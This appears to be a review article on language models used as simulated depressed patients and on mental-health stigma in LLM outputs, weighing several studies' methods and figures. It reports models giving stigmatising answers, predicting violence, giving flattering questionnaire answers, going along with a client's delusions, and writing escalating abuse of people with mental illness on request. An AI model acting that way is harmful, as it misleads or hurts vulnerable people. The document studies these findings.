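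GPT-4 played each patient twice. In one version, it received only a profile with the patient's age, occupation and symptoms. In the other, it also received one of ten short texts about stigma in an area of life such as employment or friendship. For that version, GPT-4 was instructed to play a patient who strongly agreed with the text, and to be secretive or refuse to answer whenever a question might cause stigma.

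Both versions then completed the Depression Stigma Scale, which has nine statements scored from 1 to 5. The patients with the added text averaged 31.29 out of 45, and those without it averaged 11.80. The first group agreed almost completely that depression is a sign of personal weakness (4.74) and that they would tell nobody if they had it (4.93), but they didn't think that people with depression are dangerous (1.45). These scores mostly show that GPT-4 followed its instructions. Eight of the nine statements concern other people with depression, so the scale measures agreement with the stereotypes and is a poor measure of whether the patient applies them to himself. The patients without the text showed implausibly little stigma, scoring almost exactly 1 on five of the nine statements.

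The reluctant patients made interviewing harder. An ordinary GPT-4 interviewer collected enough information for a diagnosis from every patient without the added text, but from only 39% of those with it. UPSD⁴ collected enough from 60%. Its diagnoses of the reluctant patients were also less accurate, but shame may not be the only reason. Their prompt also described their condition as severe and told them, with a likelihood that depended on the profile, to admit to serious problems the profile didn't contain.

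This patient prompt is the part that matters for later comparisons, although "UPSD⁴" properly refers to the interviewer. The prompt produces shame through a rule about refusing questions.

### Training patients on inner monologues

Lan and colleagues wanted simulated patients to show shame only when the conversation provokes it. In *SSR*, short for "stigmatized self-reflection", they trained models to write a patient's private thoughts before each reply. They began with four collections of dialogue.

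| Collection | Language | Who spoke as the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Street | English | Clients in 1,254 real therapy sessions |
| Client Reaction | Chinese | Clients in real online counselling |
| D⁴ | Chinese | Trained crowd workers acting in 1,339 diagnostic interviews |
| ESConv | English | Crowd workers in the role of help-seekers, in 1,053 conversations |

GPT-5 read each patient's turn together with the conversation before it and looked for five behaviours:

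- avoidance ("I'd rather not talk about that")
- denial ("I'm just a little tired")
- self-blame ("It's all my fault")
- defensiveness ("Why do you keep asking about this?")
- social concern ("What will people think of me?")

A behaviour counted as self-stigma only if the context suggested that the patient had absorbed a negative belief or expected others to look down on them. Self-stigma was more common when people talked about relationships or identity than when they talked about education or health.

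For each reply that GPT-5 marked, another OpenAI model read the reply and then wrote an inner monologue of 200 to 400 words explaining how the patient arrived at it. The monologue had to move through Corrigan's four stages without naming them. If the warehouse worker had told a therapist he was fine, just tired, the monologue might begin with what people at work say about depression and end with his decision to mention only his sleep.

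The team then fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to produce the monologue before the reply. Half of the training dialogues contained no self-stigma. Lan and colleagues matched these as closely as they could to the others by language, source, life events and symptoms, so that the models would have to learn more than a link between, say, divorce and shame. They also never split a conversation between the training and test sets.

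### Whether the shame appears at the right time

To test the models, Lan and colleagues gave them unfinished conversations of two kinds. In the triggering ones the original patient had gone on to express self-stigma, and in the neutral ones not. GPT-5 judged whether each new reply expressed it. The team summarised the results in a score called contextual F1. Let TP be the number of triggering contexts in which the model expresses self-stigma and FN the number in which it doesn't. Let FP be the number of neutral contexts in which it does and TN the number in which it doesn't. Then

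positive score = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

negative score = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

and contextual F1 is the average of the two. With 100 contexts of each kind, a model that expressed shame every time would have a positive score of 200/300, or 67%, and a negative score of 0, for an average of 33%. A model that expressed shame half the time regardless of context would score 50%.

The table gives the published averages. The last two columns are calculated from the published positive and negative scores, assuming the two sets of contexts were the same size, as the balanced sampling suggests.

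| Simulated patient | Contextual F1 | Shame in triggering contexts | Shame in neutral contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B without fine-tuning | 39% | 91% | 92% |
| Patient-Ψ prompt on GPT-5.1 | 49% | 48% | 49% |
| UPSD⁴ prompt on GPT-5.1 | 52% | 46% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning | 53% | 75% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B with SSR | 57% | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SSR | 59% | 47% | 27% |

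The SSR models score highest, but not far above the 50% that a model could reach while ignoring the conversation. The prompts score only slightly above 50%, and Patient-Ψ expresses shame equally often in both kinds of context. GPT-5 judged that Qwen without fine-tuning portrayed nearly every patient as ashamed in nearly every reply.

Three people with graduate training in mental health or psychiatry also rated 350 dialogues on 9-point scales, without knowing which system had produced them.

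| Source of the replies | Stigma, neutral context | Stigma, triggering context | Authenticity, neutral context | Authenticity, triggering context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference dialogues | 3.39 | 6.32 | 5.74 | 6.68 |
| Patient-Ψ | 4.58 | 5.22 | 5.58 | 6.40 |
| UPSD⁴ | 3.26 | 4.20 | 5.45 | 6.44 |
| SSR | 2.84 | 4.17 | 6.09 | 6.71 |

The reference patients were much more ashamed when provoked than in ordinary conversation, with a rise of 2.93 points. Shame rose by 1.33 points in SSR patients, 0.94 in UPSD⁴ patients and 0.64 in Patient-Ψ patients. SSR reproduced the change best, though less than half of it. Its levels of shame were the furthest from the reference, differing by 2.70 points summed over the two contexts, compared with 2.29 for Patient-Ψ and 2.25 for UPSD⁴. Patient-Ψ patients were too ashamed in ordinary conversation, and SSR patients were not ashamed enough when provoked.

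The large rise in the reference dialogues comes partly from how the team chose them. The team counted a context as triggering because GPT-5 judged that the patient in it had expressed self-stigma. Another real patient at the same point in the conversation might not have done so. Even a perfect simulation of patients in general would therefore show a smaller rise than the reference dialogues, though how much smaller is unknown.

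Models respond weakly to their interviewers in other respects too. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, measured how much information a counsellor's emotion adds about the patient's next level of distress, once the patient's current level is known. It added 0.019 bits in ESConv and 0.001 bits in conversations written by GPT-4o. Instructing GPT-4o to make each patient respond to the counsellor raised its figure only to 0.002. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same approach closed less than 15% of the gap with ESConv. In these experiments a single model wrote both sides of the conversation, and distress is broader than shame. But to become ashamed at the right moment, a simulated patient has to react to what the other person has just said, and better prompting does not seem to achieve that.

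### Too much self-blame and too little argument

The simulated patients also expressed shame in a narrow range of ways. Self-blame made up 64% of the self-stigma in the baseline models' replies and 50 to 55% after SSR training, which was closer to the share in the source dialogues. The next table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for how well each system reproduced the original patient's behaviour at the same point in the dialogue. A perfect match would score 100.

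| Behaviour | Llama with SSR | Qwen with SSR | Patient-Ψ | UPSD⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 49.7 | 41.7 | 25.4 | 52.5 |
| Denial | 25.8 | 41.2 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Self-blame | 68.0 | 67.9 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| Defensiveness | 25.0 | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Social concern | 30.8 | 36.4 | 9.3 | 14.5 |

UPSD⁴ did well on avoidance, as expected, since its prompt tells the patient to refuse questions. It never matched the original patient on denial or defensiveness, and Patient-Ψ rarely did. Both behaviours involve contradicting the interviewer or getting annoyed, and Lan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the training that makes models agreeable.

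Gong and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a larger set of generated counselling conversations. Self-doubt was the most common emotion in the generated patients' messages, at 14%, but it was not among the top five in ESConv, where the most common labels were neutral and gratitude. Self-doubt is not the same as self-stigma, and a model assigned the labels. Still, the result fits a stereotype of depressed patients as people who blame themselves for everything and never get angry at the doctor.

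In *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Patient-Ψ cooperated in 87.9% of its reactions. The team reduced cooperation to 60.8% by training a small model on counselling sessions in which another model had rewritten some replies to make the client resist. Counsellors rated the trained model as more realistic, at 2.39 out of 3 compared with 1.87. However, the team treated less cooperation as better and included no real clients in the comparison, so how often a simulated patient should cooperate remains unknown.

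Clients can also resist for reasons other than shame, sometimes because the counsellor is wrong. *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling* (2023), which describes one of the collections that Lan and colleagues used, classes clients as "defending" when they insist on their own view and disagree with the counsellor.

### Scores on the self-stigma questionnaires

Lan and colleagues also had their models fill in two questionnaires. On the SSMIS, Llama with SSR averaged 6.25 in English and 6.03 in Chinese, while a version trained without the monologues averaged 4.88 and 5.10. The team interprets the higher scores as more authentic, but real patients score much lower. Göpfert and colleagues' two samples averaged about 3.5 and 3.2 across the three stages they measured. The comparison is rough, because they used a German version and left out the fourth part of the scale,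 but it suggests that the monologues moved Llama's scores further from those of real people with depression.

The second questionnaire was the Internalized Stigma of Mental Illness scale (ISMI). *The Latin American version of the internalized stigma of mental illness scale* describes its 29 statements, each rated from 1 to 4. They cover alienation, belief in stereotypes, experience of discrimination, social withdrawal and resistance to stigma. One statement is "I can't contribute anything to society because I have a mental illness".

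| Model | Average ISMI score | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen without the monologues | 1.29–1.33 | Minimal or none |
| Qwen with SSR | 2.17–2.55 | Mild to moderate |
| Llama with SSR | 2.97–3.24 | Moderate to severe |

Qwen without the monologues had hardly any internalised stigma, which would be inaccurate for many patients. Llama with SSR probably had more than most patients do, if the French figure of about a third is representative. The descriptions don't show which is more realistic, because severe self-stigma is accurate for some people but not others. The descriptions are also only conventions, and *Psychometric properties of the Internalized Stigma of Mental Illness (ISMI-10) scale* lists three ways of interpreting the scores, one of which uses no categories.

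As with the symptom questionnaires, simulated patients' scores would need to match those of real patients in both average and spread. Among the 550 people in the larger German sample, application scores averaged 2.7 points per item, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

### How far to trust the SSR results

GPT-5 identified the self-stigma in the training dialogues and then judged the models' replies. If its criteria for self-stigma are off, the SSR models will have learned those criteria and scored well for matching them, while the baselines weren't trained on them. Lan and colleagues had 11 volunteers with backgrounds in psychology check whether 1,783 turns expressed self-stigma. The volunteers agreed with one another 80.6% of the time, without a correction for chance. They didn't check the five types, so the figures for denial and defensiveness depend on GPT-5 alone. The expert ratings don't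 depend on GPT-5's judgments, and they also show SSR patients responding most to context.

The labels may also cover more than self-stigma. A patient who says "It's all my fault" could be talking about a divorce, and guilt is a symptom of depression. Lan and colleagues define self-blame to include guilt about the patient's "condition or situation", so their models may have learned to portray guilt in general.

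Every marked reply has a monologue that covers the full sequence from awareness through agreement and application to harm. "What will people think of me?" requires only awareness, but its monologue had to include the other three stages. The German data suggest that many real patients stop at awareness, so a model trained on these monologues may learn that anyone who worries about other people's judgments also agrees with them.

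Some of the reference dialogues were acted. For *D4*, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2022) used a chatbot to collect 478 symptom reports, 68 of them from people who said a clinic had diagnosed them with depression. Crowd workers, most of whom did not have depression, then played the patients after reading explanations of the symptoms and some patients' accounts of their feelings. Professionals rejected interviews that did not meet clinical standards, and 1,339 of 4,428 passed all the checks. But the reports cover symptoms such as mood, sleep and appetite, not what the person thinks about being ill. Any shame in the interviews is therefore largely the actor's idea of how a depressed person would feel, which may be a stereotype. ESConv is less clear-cut because, according to *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), the crowd workers who acted as help-seekers first completed a survey about their own problems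 and emotions.

The authenticity ratings are also hard to interpret because the experts rated SSR replies in neutral contexts as more authentic than the reference dialogues (6.09 versus 5.74). A simulation can't be more like the reference than the reference is, so the raters must have been judging how well the replies fitted their expectations of patients. With three raters, small differences could also be due to chance. *The Average Patient* similarly criticises earlier tests of simulated patients for measuring whether a transcript looks plausible to a rater.

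### Whether simulated patients should be ashamed at all

Lan and colleagues warn that inaccurate or biased portrayals of self-stigma could reinforce stereotypes and mislead trainees about how patients behave. They recommend using the models only for training and research under expert supervision. A student who meets only one or two simulated patients could not detect such a stereotype.

Leaving self-stigma out of simulated patients also causes problems. *Honest, Open, Proud to support disclosure decisions and to decrease stigma's impact* reports that self-stigma predicts worse symptoms and suicidality over time, so clinicians need to recognise it. Patients with the most self-stigma may show it least, because they say the least. Developers also need simulated patients who hide things. In the UPSD⁴ study, the ordinary GPT-4 interviewer would have seemed able to assess everybody if it had been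 tested only on the open patients.

These considerations favour including self-stigma, but not in every patient. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) argues that developers should choose features such as stigma to suit the research question, rather than treat them as parts of a single measure of realism. A teacher could reasonably make all the patients ashamed for an exercise in drawing out a reluctant patient, provided the students know it. A test of a screening program needs a more representative mixture, including patients who know about the prejudice and reject it, and patients who avoid a question for reasons unrelated to their illness. Otherwise a program that interpreted every evasive answer as shame would do well on the test but misjudge many of the people who later used it.

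## What models say about mental illness when they are not playing a patient

A simulated patient's statements about being ill depend so heavily on the persona prompt that they reveal little about the underlying model. To test whether a model shows stigma outside role-play, researchers ask it how it would treat someone with a mental illness, or have it write a story about such a person. Direct and indirect tests disagree often enough that a tolerant score on a questionnaire is weak evidence about anything else the model writes.

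### Living next door to John

The best-known direct test comes from *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), in which Jared Moore and colleagues asked whether a chatbot could do a therapist's job. They borrowed a survey that has tracked American attitudes since 1996. Respondents learn about a person, named John or Maria depending on the version. They then say how willing they would be to work closely with that person, be friends, spend an evening together, live next door, and have the person marry into the family. They also say how likely the person is to be violent towards others.

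Each of the four stories describes a man named John. In the depression story, he has felt flat and worthless for two weeks and can't sleep. In the alcohol dependence story, he drinks twice as much as he used to, sweats when he tries to stop, and cancels plans. In the schizophrenia story, he hears voices, thinks people are spying on him, and paces his room at night. In the control story, he has "daily troubles" and sometimes worries or sleeps badly, but gets along well. The first three stories meet the criteria for those conditions, but none of the four names a diagnosis or mentions violence.

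The team varied the person's sex, race and education to make 18 versions of each story. It put every question separately to GPT-4o, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and the older Llama 2. No model showed stigma towards the John with daily troubles. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers about the ill characters 38% of the time, and the largest Llama did so 75% of the time. The figures for alcohol dependence alone were 43% and 79%. All the models except the smallest Llama showed significantly more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. No model gave an answer that accepted the drinker marrying into the family, and the largest Llama almost always rated the man who heard voices as likely to be violent.

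GPT-4o's answers about the drinker are oddly inconsistent. They accept being his friend but reject spending an evening with him, working closely with him or living next door to him. Each question came in a new conversation, so earlier answers could not affect later ones. The 38% is therefore closer to a count of reactions to six differently worded questions than to a measure of how strong a single attitude is. The models also gave their most probable answer every time, so the answers to the 18 versions of a story are nearly repetitions rather than 18 separate opinions.

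Larger models did not reliably show less stigma. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the version with 70 billion parameters showed the least, followed by the 405-billion version and then the 8-billion version. Llama 2 is hard to rank because it gave usable answers to only 198 of the 1,008 questions.

These results come from models given a long introductory prompt stating that they were expert therapists, that therapists treat clients equally and that they should not stigmatise a client. With one exception, models showed no more stigma with this prompt than without it. The therapist role makes some answers harder to interpret, since a real therapist would refuse to befriend a client or welcome one into the family. But the models accepted the man with daily troubles every time, so professional ethics could explain the refusals only if the models saw just the ill characters as clients, and it can't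 explain why a model would expect violence.

### What people answer

Whether 38% is high depends on how people respond to the same stories. Moore and colleagues compared the models with 1,171 Americans who took the survey in 2018. They report that GPT-4o showed less stigma than people towards depression and about as much towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence. But they also report that people showed less stigma towards those two conditions than towards depression or even daily troubles.

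That order is hard to believe. Pescosolido, Halpern-Manners and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Public Stigma of Mental Illness in the US, 1996-2018*, analysed the same survey and found that people's wish to keep away from a depressed person fell sharply between 2006 and 2018. It did not fall for the other two conditions, and more people came to see schizophrenia as dangerous. *Changes in mental illness stigma over 30 years* describes a widening gap between attitudes to depression and to schizophrenia. According to *The German population's attitude towards mental disorders*, Americans in 2018 rejected the depressed character only slightly more than the one with daily troubles. A scale scored backwards could produce the order Moore's team reports, but that is a guess. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that GPT-4o matches the public on schizophrenia is unreliable.

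For depression, the figures from Pescosolido and colleagues are a usable benchmark. In 2018, an estimated 29% of respondents would not work closely with the depressed character, and 35% of women and 43% of men would not want the character in the family. Averaged over the five questions about contact, the refusal rate was about 19% for women and 26% for men. Interviewers asked these questions face to face, so people also had a reason to be polite.

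The figures also count "don't know" as a refusal, whereas later work on models counts it as acceptance. Answering "don't know" to every question would therefore make a model look perfectly tolerant but make people look hostile.

### Asking for the reasons

A multiple-choice answer doesn't show why the model chose it. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) had eight models write out their reasoning as well as their answers. The researchers, who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, kept the four stories and added four more, on bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, eating disorders and psychosis. Each story had three versions, and each version was paired with 14 questions, for a total of 336 prompts per model.

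Two clinical psychologists listed forms of stigma, including assuming that people with mental illness are dangerous or incompetent, wanting distance from them, and accepting them only if they get treatment. Software then tagged passages in the models' reasoning, and the psychologists rated 100 of the tagged examples from 1 (no stigma) to 5 (overt stigma). They used only 49 to refine the categories, leaving out examples with average ratings below 2 and those showing a fault that appeared only when the model was acting as a therapist. Claude Opus 4.5 then tagged all the reasoning, and a piece of reasoning counted as stigmatising if it contained at least one passage rated 2 or higher.

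By this measure, all eight models showed more stigma in their reasoning than in their final answers. One model would let a depressed woman marry into the family because depression is treatable, which implies that a family could fairly reject someone with an untreatable illness. It added that "the ethical stance opposes stigma", which seemed to treat accepting her as a good deed. Another wrote that the state of a man with schizophrenia "requires treatment, not socializing". When the team counted only passages rated 3 or higher, the gap remained for most models but mostly disappeared for the Llama models.

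This is also the best evidence on models newer than GPT-4o, although today's strongest models are newer still. The more capable Claude models chose fewer stigmatising answers, but their reasoning did not improve as much. Writing out the reasoning first also made the final answers more tolerant. Playing a therapist tended to improve the final answers, but most models reasoned worse in that role than when they answered as an ordinary person.

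### What the tags measure

Some of the gap between reasoning and answers comes from length. A single-letter answer gives a model one chance to show prejudice, while an explanation of 30 to 50 words gives it several. If an explanation makes three points and each independently has a 15% chance of being tagged, 39% of explanations will have at least one tag (1 − 0.85³). There is also no human comparison, because no people wrote out their reasons for answers to the same questions. The participants who discussed Avery did write out their reasons, and annotators found stigma in nearly half of their answers.

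The tags also cover remarks that would not usually be called stigma. In the eating-disorder story, a man weighs himself most mornings, tracks the calories in everything he eats and sometimes skips dinners out. One model remarked that he "shows signs of an eating disorder", and the psychologists gave this a severity of 3 because it did not account for the fashion for clean eating. But Sankar and colleagues wrote the story to depict an eating disorder, so the model had recognised the condition they intended. Eating disorders and bipolar disorder were among the conditions with the most tags, and the most common type in both was this one, for treating normal behaviour as a symptom.

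The control story, about a healthy character with daily troubles, shows most clearly why the tags are hard to read as a measure of prejudice against illness. If they measured it, this character should have received the fewest. But three of the four models that the team describes in detail each received 40 to 58 tags for this character, over 42 answers, and only 25 to 37 for the character with borderline personality disorder. Half of the questions behind these counts ask what caused the person's situation or whether the person is ill, which encourages a model to look for symptoms. The low count for borderline personality disorder may reflect the story, whose character holds a job and keeps close friends, more than the condition. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* mentions other studies that found that models judge people with this diagnosis negatively.

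The remaining model was Claude Opus 4.5, with 18 tags for daily troubles and 21 for borderline personality disorder. It may use less stigmatizing language than the others, but it was also the judge, and a model may fail to tag the kinds of phrases it writes itself. The psychologists checked 100 examples and agreed with 95% of Claude's tags, but found that it had missed about 8% of the stigma. They could see Claude's tags as they decided, which made agreement easier than it was for the annotators in Baes's study, who labelled their texts from scratch.

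The tags for danger are more convincing. They cluster in schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, the two conditions with the worst results in the earlier multiple-choice test. One model called it "unsafe" to work with the man who heard voices, although he had threatened nobody. Models also reason this way about real clinical data, according to Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026).

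The models' answers never expressed the common beliefs that people with mental illness can't recover or that their illness is a weakness of character, even though one question was whether the person's "own bad character" caused the situation. People talking about Avery expressed blame more often than any other kind of stigma. The comparison is rough, because Avery was depressed and most of the fear in the models' answers concerned other conditions, but it suggests that models reproduce some of people's prejudices and not others.

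### Nick and the empty room

Xi Wang, a doctoral student at Peking University, and colleagues used both a direct and an indirect test in a study published in *Nature Health*. They first asked models including Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek to evaluate statements such as the claim that "a lack of self-discipline" causes mental illness, according to SafetyNews New Zealand's *AI Chatbots play growing role from hiring to health care* (2026). The models' responses were generally less stigmatising than those of the thousands of people surveyed earlier.

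The team then asked the models to finish 51 short stories, in English and in Chinese. In one, Nick applies for the empty room in a shared flat. He seems ideal and says something about his health, and the model continues from the words "After discussing privately, the current roommates". The roommates were more likely to welcome Nick if he said he was healthy than if he said he had HIV or a mental illness. Other stories are about a student award, a work project or a road trip with friends. Across all the stories, models were 13 to 17 times more likely to write a negative ending for a character with a health condition.

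Only the health information changed, so it must have caused the difference. The size of the effect is harder to picture because a ratio doesn't show how common negative endings were. Suppose the ratio is 15 and healthy characters had a negative ending in 2% of stories. Ill characters then had one in 30% of stories if the ratio compares probabilities, or about 23% if it compares odds. A probability ratio of 15 is possible only if healthy characters had negative endings in less than 7% of stories, since a probability can't exceed 100%.

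A bad ending is also hard to interpret. Flatmates do turn people away for being ill, and a writer who depicts this may be describing prejudice without sharing it. In Corrigan's stages, the story shows awareness of a stereotype, while the questionnaire measures agreement with it. The models' scores on both tests are consistent with awareness of discrimination and disapproval of it. The 399 people who received the same scenarios were up to 23 times more likely to write a negative story for an ill character, and they may also have been predicting how others would behave.

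The ratio combines mental illness with HIV, and the comparison character says he is in good health. A third version of Nick, with asthma, would show how much of the rejection comes from stigma and how much from reluctance to live with any sick person. Each story also came from a single request. The team now plans to study longer conversations, in which the bias might build up or the model might correct it.

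### Hostile text

In *Navigating the Rabbit Hole*, Magu and colleagues (2025) analysed what a model wrote when it started with a statement about one group of people and was repeatedly asked to make the text more toxic. As the text escalated, the model began to attack groups that the opening statement had not mentioned, and people with mental illnesses became frequent targets.

The result suggests that models still associate mental illness with contempt after instruction tuning, and that this association can reappear when they are repeatedly asked for more abuse. But people who simulate patients don't make such extreme requests, and a persona prompt gives the model a particular person to portray rather than an open choice of whom to insult. Magu's findings are probably a better guide to what a malicious user could extract from a model than to what a student would meet in a practice interview.

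### What each test can miss

| Test | What the model produces | What can stay out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire or multiple choice | A letter or a number | The reasons for the answer, and any opinion behind "do not know" |
| Reasoning before an answer | A short explanation | Associations that shape the answer without appearing in the explanation |
| Story completion | The behaviour of other people | Whether the model treats that behaviour as right |
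| Escalating hostile text | Abuse on request | Whether the model would write any of it without the request |

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to pass for the wrong reasons, because their purpose is obvious and models give more flattering answers when a questionnaire makes clear what it measures. Language also affects the scores, as both models in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese than in English. Sankar and colleagues cite research by Bai and others in which models that seemed unbiased on explicit questions still showed biased associations in the text they generated and the decisions they made.

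Written reasoning reveals more, but it is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. The team told the models that their scratchpad was private, but the training that makes their answers polite also shaped what they wrote there. Earlier studies have found that such explanations can leave out what determined the answer.

A single story looks like any other writing request, so the model has little reason to treat it as a test. But it is unclear whose opinion the story expresses. The researcher could make this clearer by asking the model, after the flatmates have turned Nick down, whether they were right.

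### Whether the bias carries over into character

Stigma in a model's answers outside role-play probably carries over into role-play, because a short persona prompt leaves the model to fill in most of the character from learned associations. If the largest Llama model predicts violence from a withdrawn man who hears voices, it might well add threats or a police record when a one-line prompt tells it to play a man with schizophrenia.

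The tests also resemble role-play. A language model has no neighbours and no family for anyone to marry into, so it can only answer Moore's questions by imagining someone who does. To write a story about Nick, it has to write several characters. Sankar and colleagues summarise work by Liu, Diab and Fried, who found that models writing at length as a given kind of person sometimes fell back on stereotypical opinions. Models seem to overstate symptoms both when acting as therapists, by finding them in ordinary worries, and when acting as patients, by reporting too many.

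However, most of these tests measure how other people treat someone who is ill. A model that rejects John would probably show it when playing his neighbour or answering Nova's questions about Avery. The survey answers don't show how the model would play John himself, who might be afraid of his neighbours or not think about them at all.

A second experiment by Moore and colleagues shows that survey answers may reveal little about how models behave in conversation. They sent the same models messages from imaginary clients, including one who wondered why everyone was acting normally "when I know I'm actually dead". No model told the client that they were alive, and all invited the client to say more. GPT-4o and the largest Llama responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time, whereas 16 human therapists responded appropriately to 93% of the full set of messages. Although these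 models were reluctant in the survey to associate with people with psychotic symptoms, they erred in conversation by going along with the delusions.

No model in the reasoning study described mental illness as a personal weakness, but self-blame made up most of the self-stigma in Lan's simulated patients. The comparison is limited because the two studies mostly used different models and a patient's guilt is not always about being ill. Still, models playing a patient can evidently express a harsh judgement that models do not make when they are not role-playing, and for some patients that is an accurate portrayal.

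So a model's own answers about depression are probably a poor guide to how it will play a depressed patient. Schizophrenia and alcohol dependence are more worrying, because models' answers show the most stigma towards them, while most of the role-play research concerns depression. It is hard to infer from cheerful or overly symptomatic depressed characters whether a simulated patient with schizophrenia will seem dangerous. Nobody seems to have tested the same models both on their own answers and in role-play. The five models in Moore's survey differ in how often they predict violence from the man who hears voices, so a researcher could have each one play him and check whether those that predict the most violence also write the most threatening patient.

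## Whether the bias can be traced to training data

When a simulated patient sounds like a stereotype, the usual explanation is that the model learned the stereotype from what people write. The argument has four steps:

1. People's writing about mental illness contains stigma.
2. Models learn associations from that writing.
3. Simulated patients show the same pattern.
4. The simulated patients therefore inherited the pattern from the writing.

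There is good evidence that training text contains stigma about mental illness, since annotators have found it in news stories, Reddit posts and interviews. Developers' filters probably leave much of it in, because Baes and colleagues found that classifiers for toxicity and hate speech detect it poorly. The evidence that models learn stigma from this text is indirect. It comes from experiments on other subjects, in which researchers changed the training text and the model's answers changed too.

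The third step is the weakest. Posts on r/depression are mostly bleak, but models playing people with depression write cheerful ones, so the models are not simply reproducing what depressed people write. Models' survey answers do resemble public stigma in predicting violence from a man who hears voices, but the models were not role-playing when they gave those answers.

A match between a model's output and human writing doesn't by itself show that the model learned a bias from its training data. More women than men receive a mental-health diagnosis, so a model could associate depression with women because of prejudiced text, accurate health statistics or both. "Training data" is also ambiguous, because instruction tuning uses data too. A developer who wants to remove a bias needs to know whether it came from web pages or from the people who rated the model's answers.

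Agreement between models is suggestive but has the same problem. *StereoTales* (2026) looked for harmful stereotypes, for example about Jews and women, in the output of 23 models from 10 providers. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which the paper describes as a hint of a structural origin. Shared web text would explain this overlap, but so would similar tuning methods. Some developers also train new models on the output of older ones. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier, tuned models to filter the text for its first phase of training and to write some of it.

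### Three meanings of "internalise"

Researchers who say that a model has internalised stigma can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the model can state the stereotype, for example by mentioning violence when asked what prejudices people hold about schizophrenia. This shows only knowledge of the stereotype, which a model also needs to recognise stigma or to play a prejudiced neighbour.

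In a stronger sense, a model reproduces stigma if it uses the stereotype when nothing in the prompt calls for it. A researcher could test this by asking for a day in the life of a man with schizophrenia and of a man with diabetes, in otherwise identical prompts, and counting how often violence or the police appear in each. The rejections of Nick in the flatmate story are evidence of this kind, though not for mental illness alone.

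In the strongest sense, the stereotype shapes the model's answers across tasks and personas. The model would have to portray a man with schizophrenia as dangerous in stories, interviews and survey answers, whatever his age or job and however the researcher worded the request. No study appears to have shown this for mental illness. Models give tolerant answers to questionnaires but write less tolerant stories, which suggests that the bias depends heavily on the task.

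### Filling in the blank

The first researchers to look for mental-health stigma in language models studied an older type that can't role-play a patient. In *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*, Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022) tested models that learn by predicting hidden words in a sentence. They gave the models sentences such as "___ has depression", "___ is looking for a therapist for depression" and "___ takes medication for depression", repeating each with 11 mental illnesses and, where the wording allowed a comparison, 11 physical ones such as diabetes and pneumonia. They then totaled the probabilities of female words ("she", "mother", "Mary"), male words, and words that reveal no gender, ignoring any word with a probability below 1%.

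RoBERTa, which was trained mainly on web text, gave female words a total probability of 32% and male words 19% in the sentences about mental illness. The gap was widest in sentences about receiving treatment, where the totals were 34% and 19%. The table shows the female total minus the male total.

| Model | Main source of text | Gap, mental illnesses | Gap, physical illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
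| RoBERTa | The web | 13 points | 4 points |
| MentalRoBERTa | Reddit forums on mental health | 5 points | – |
| ClinicalLongformer | Medical notes | −4 points | −5 points |

RoBERTa's preference for women was therefore mostly specific to mental illness, while ClinicalLongformer slightly preferred men whatever the illness.

MentalRoBERTa is a version of RoBERTa with further training on Reddit posts, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how the extra text affects bias. The gender gap was smaller in MentalRoBERTa, perhaps partly because the model had learned to fill the blank with "OP", Reddit's abbreviation for the person who started a discussion. But in sentences that Lin and colleagues based on the AQ-27, the questionnaire behind the Avery interview, MentalRoBERTa associated women more than men with being blamed for their illness (6% versus 3%) and with provoking anger (25% versus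 14%). Both differences were larger than in RoBERTa.

The 32% and 19% figures concern who is ill, so they show a gender stereotype but provide little evidence of contempt for people with mental illness. Lin and colleagues state that they did not examine how the training data affected the models.

There is little evidence on gender bias in later models. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed gender bias, particularly against women, when assessing people for borderline and narcissistic personality disorder.

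### Looking for the stigma in the training text

*Exploring the Relationship Between Intrinsic Stigma in Masked Language Models and Training Data* (Mina, Falcão and Gonzalez-Agirre, 2024) is the most direct attempt to connect stigma in a model with its training text. The researchers rewrote Lin's sentences with the illness left blank, as in "I would feel aggravated by a man who has ___", and compared the probabilities of mental and physical illnesses. MentalRoBERTa gave mental illnesses higher probabilities for eight of the nine reactions that the AQ-27 covers. A Spanish model trained on biomedical text did the same for avoidance, blame, coercion and segregation, but gave physical illnesses higher probabilities for anger and dangerousness.

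The team then examined the sentences about illness in the Spanish model's web training text and in a large part of the Reddit posts used to train MentalRoBERTa. Software rated each sentence for warmth and competence, which psychologists use to describe stereotypes. People tend to pity groups they see as warm but incompetent, and to fear those they see as cold but capable. On Reddit, mentions of physical illness were mostly rated as warm, while mentions of mental illness ranged from cold to warm. Mina and colleagues conclude that the training text largely explains the models' behaviour.

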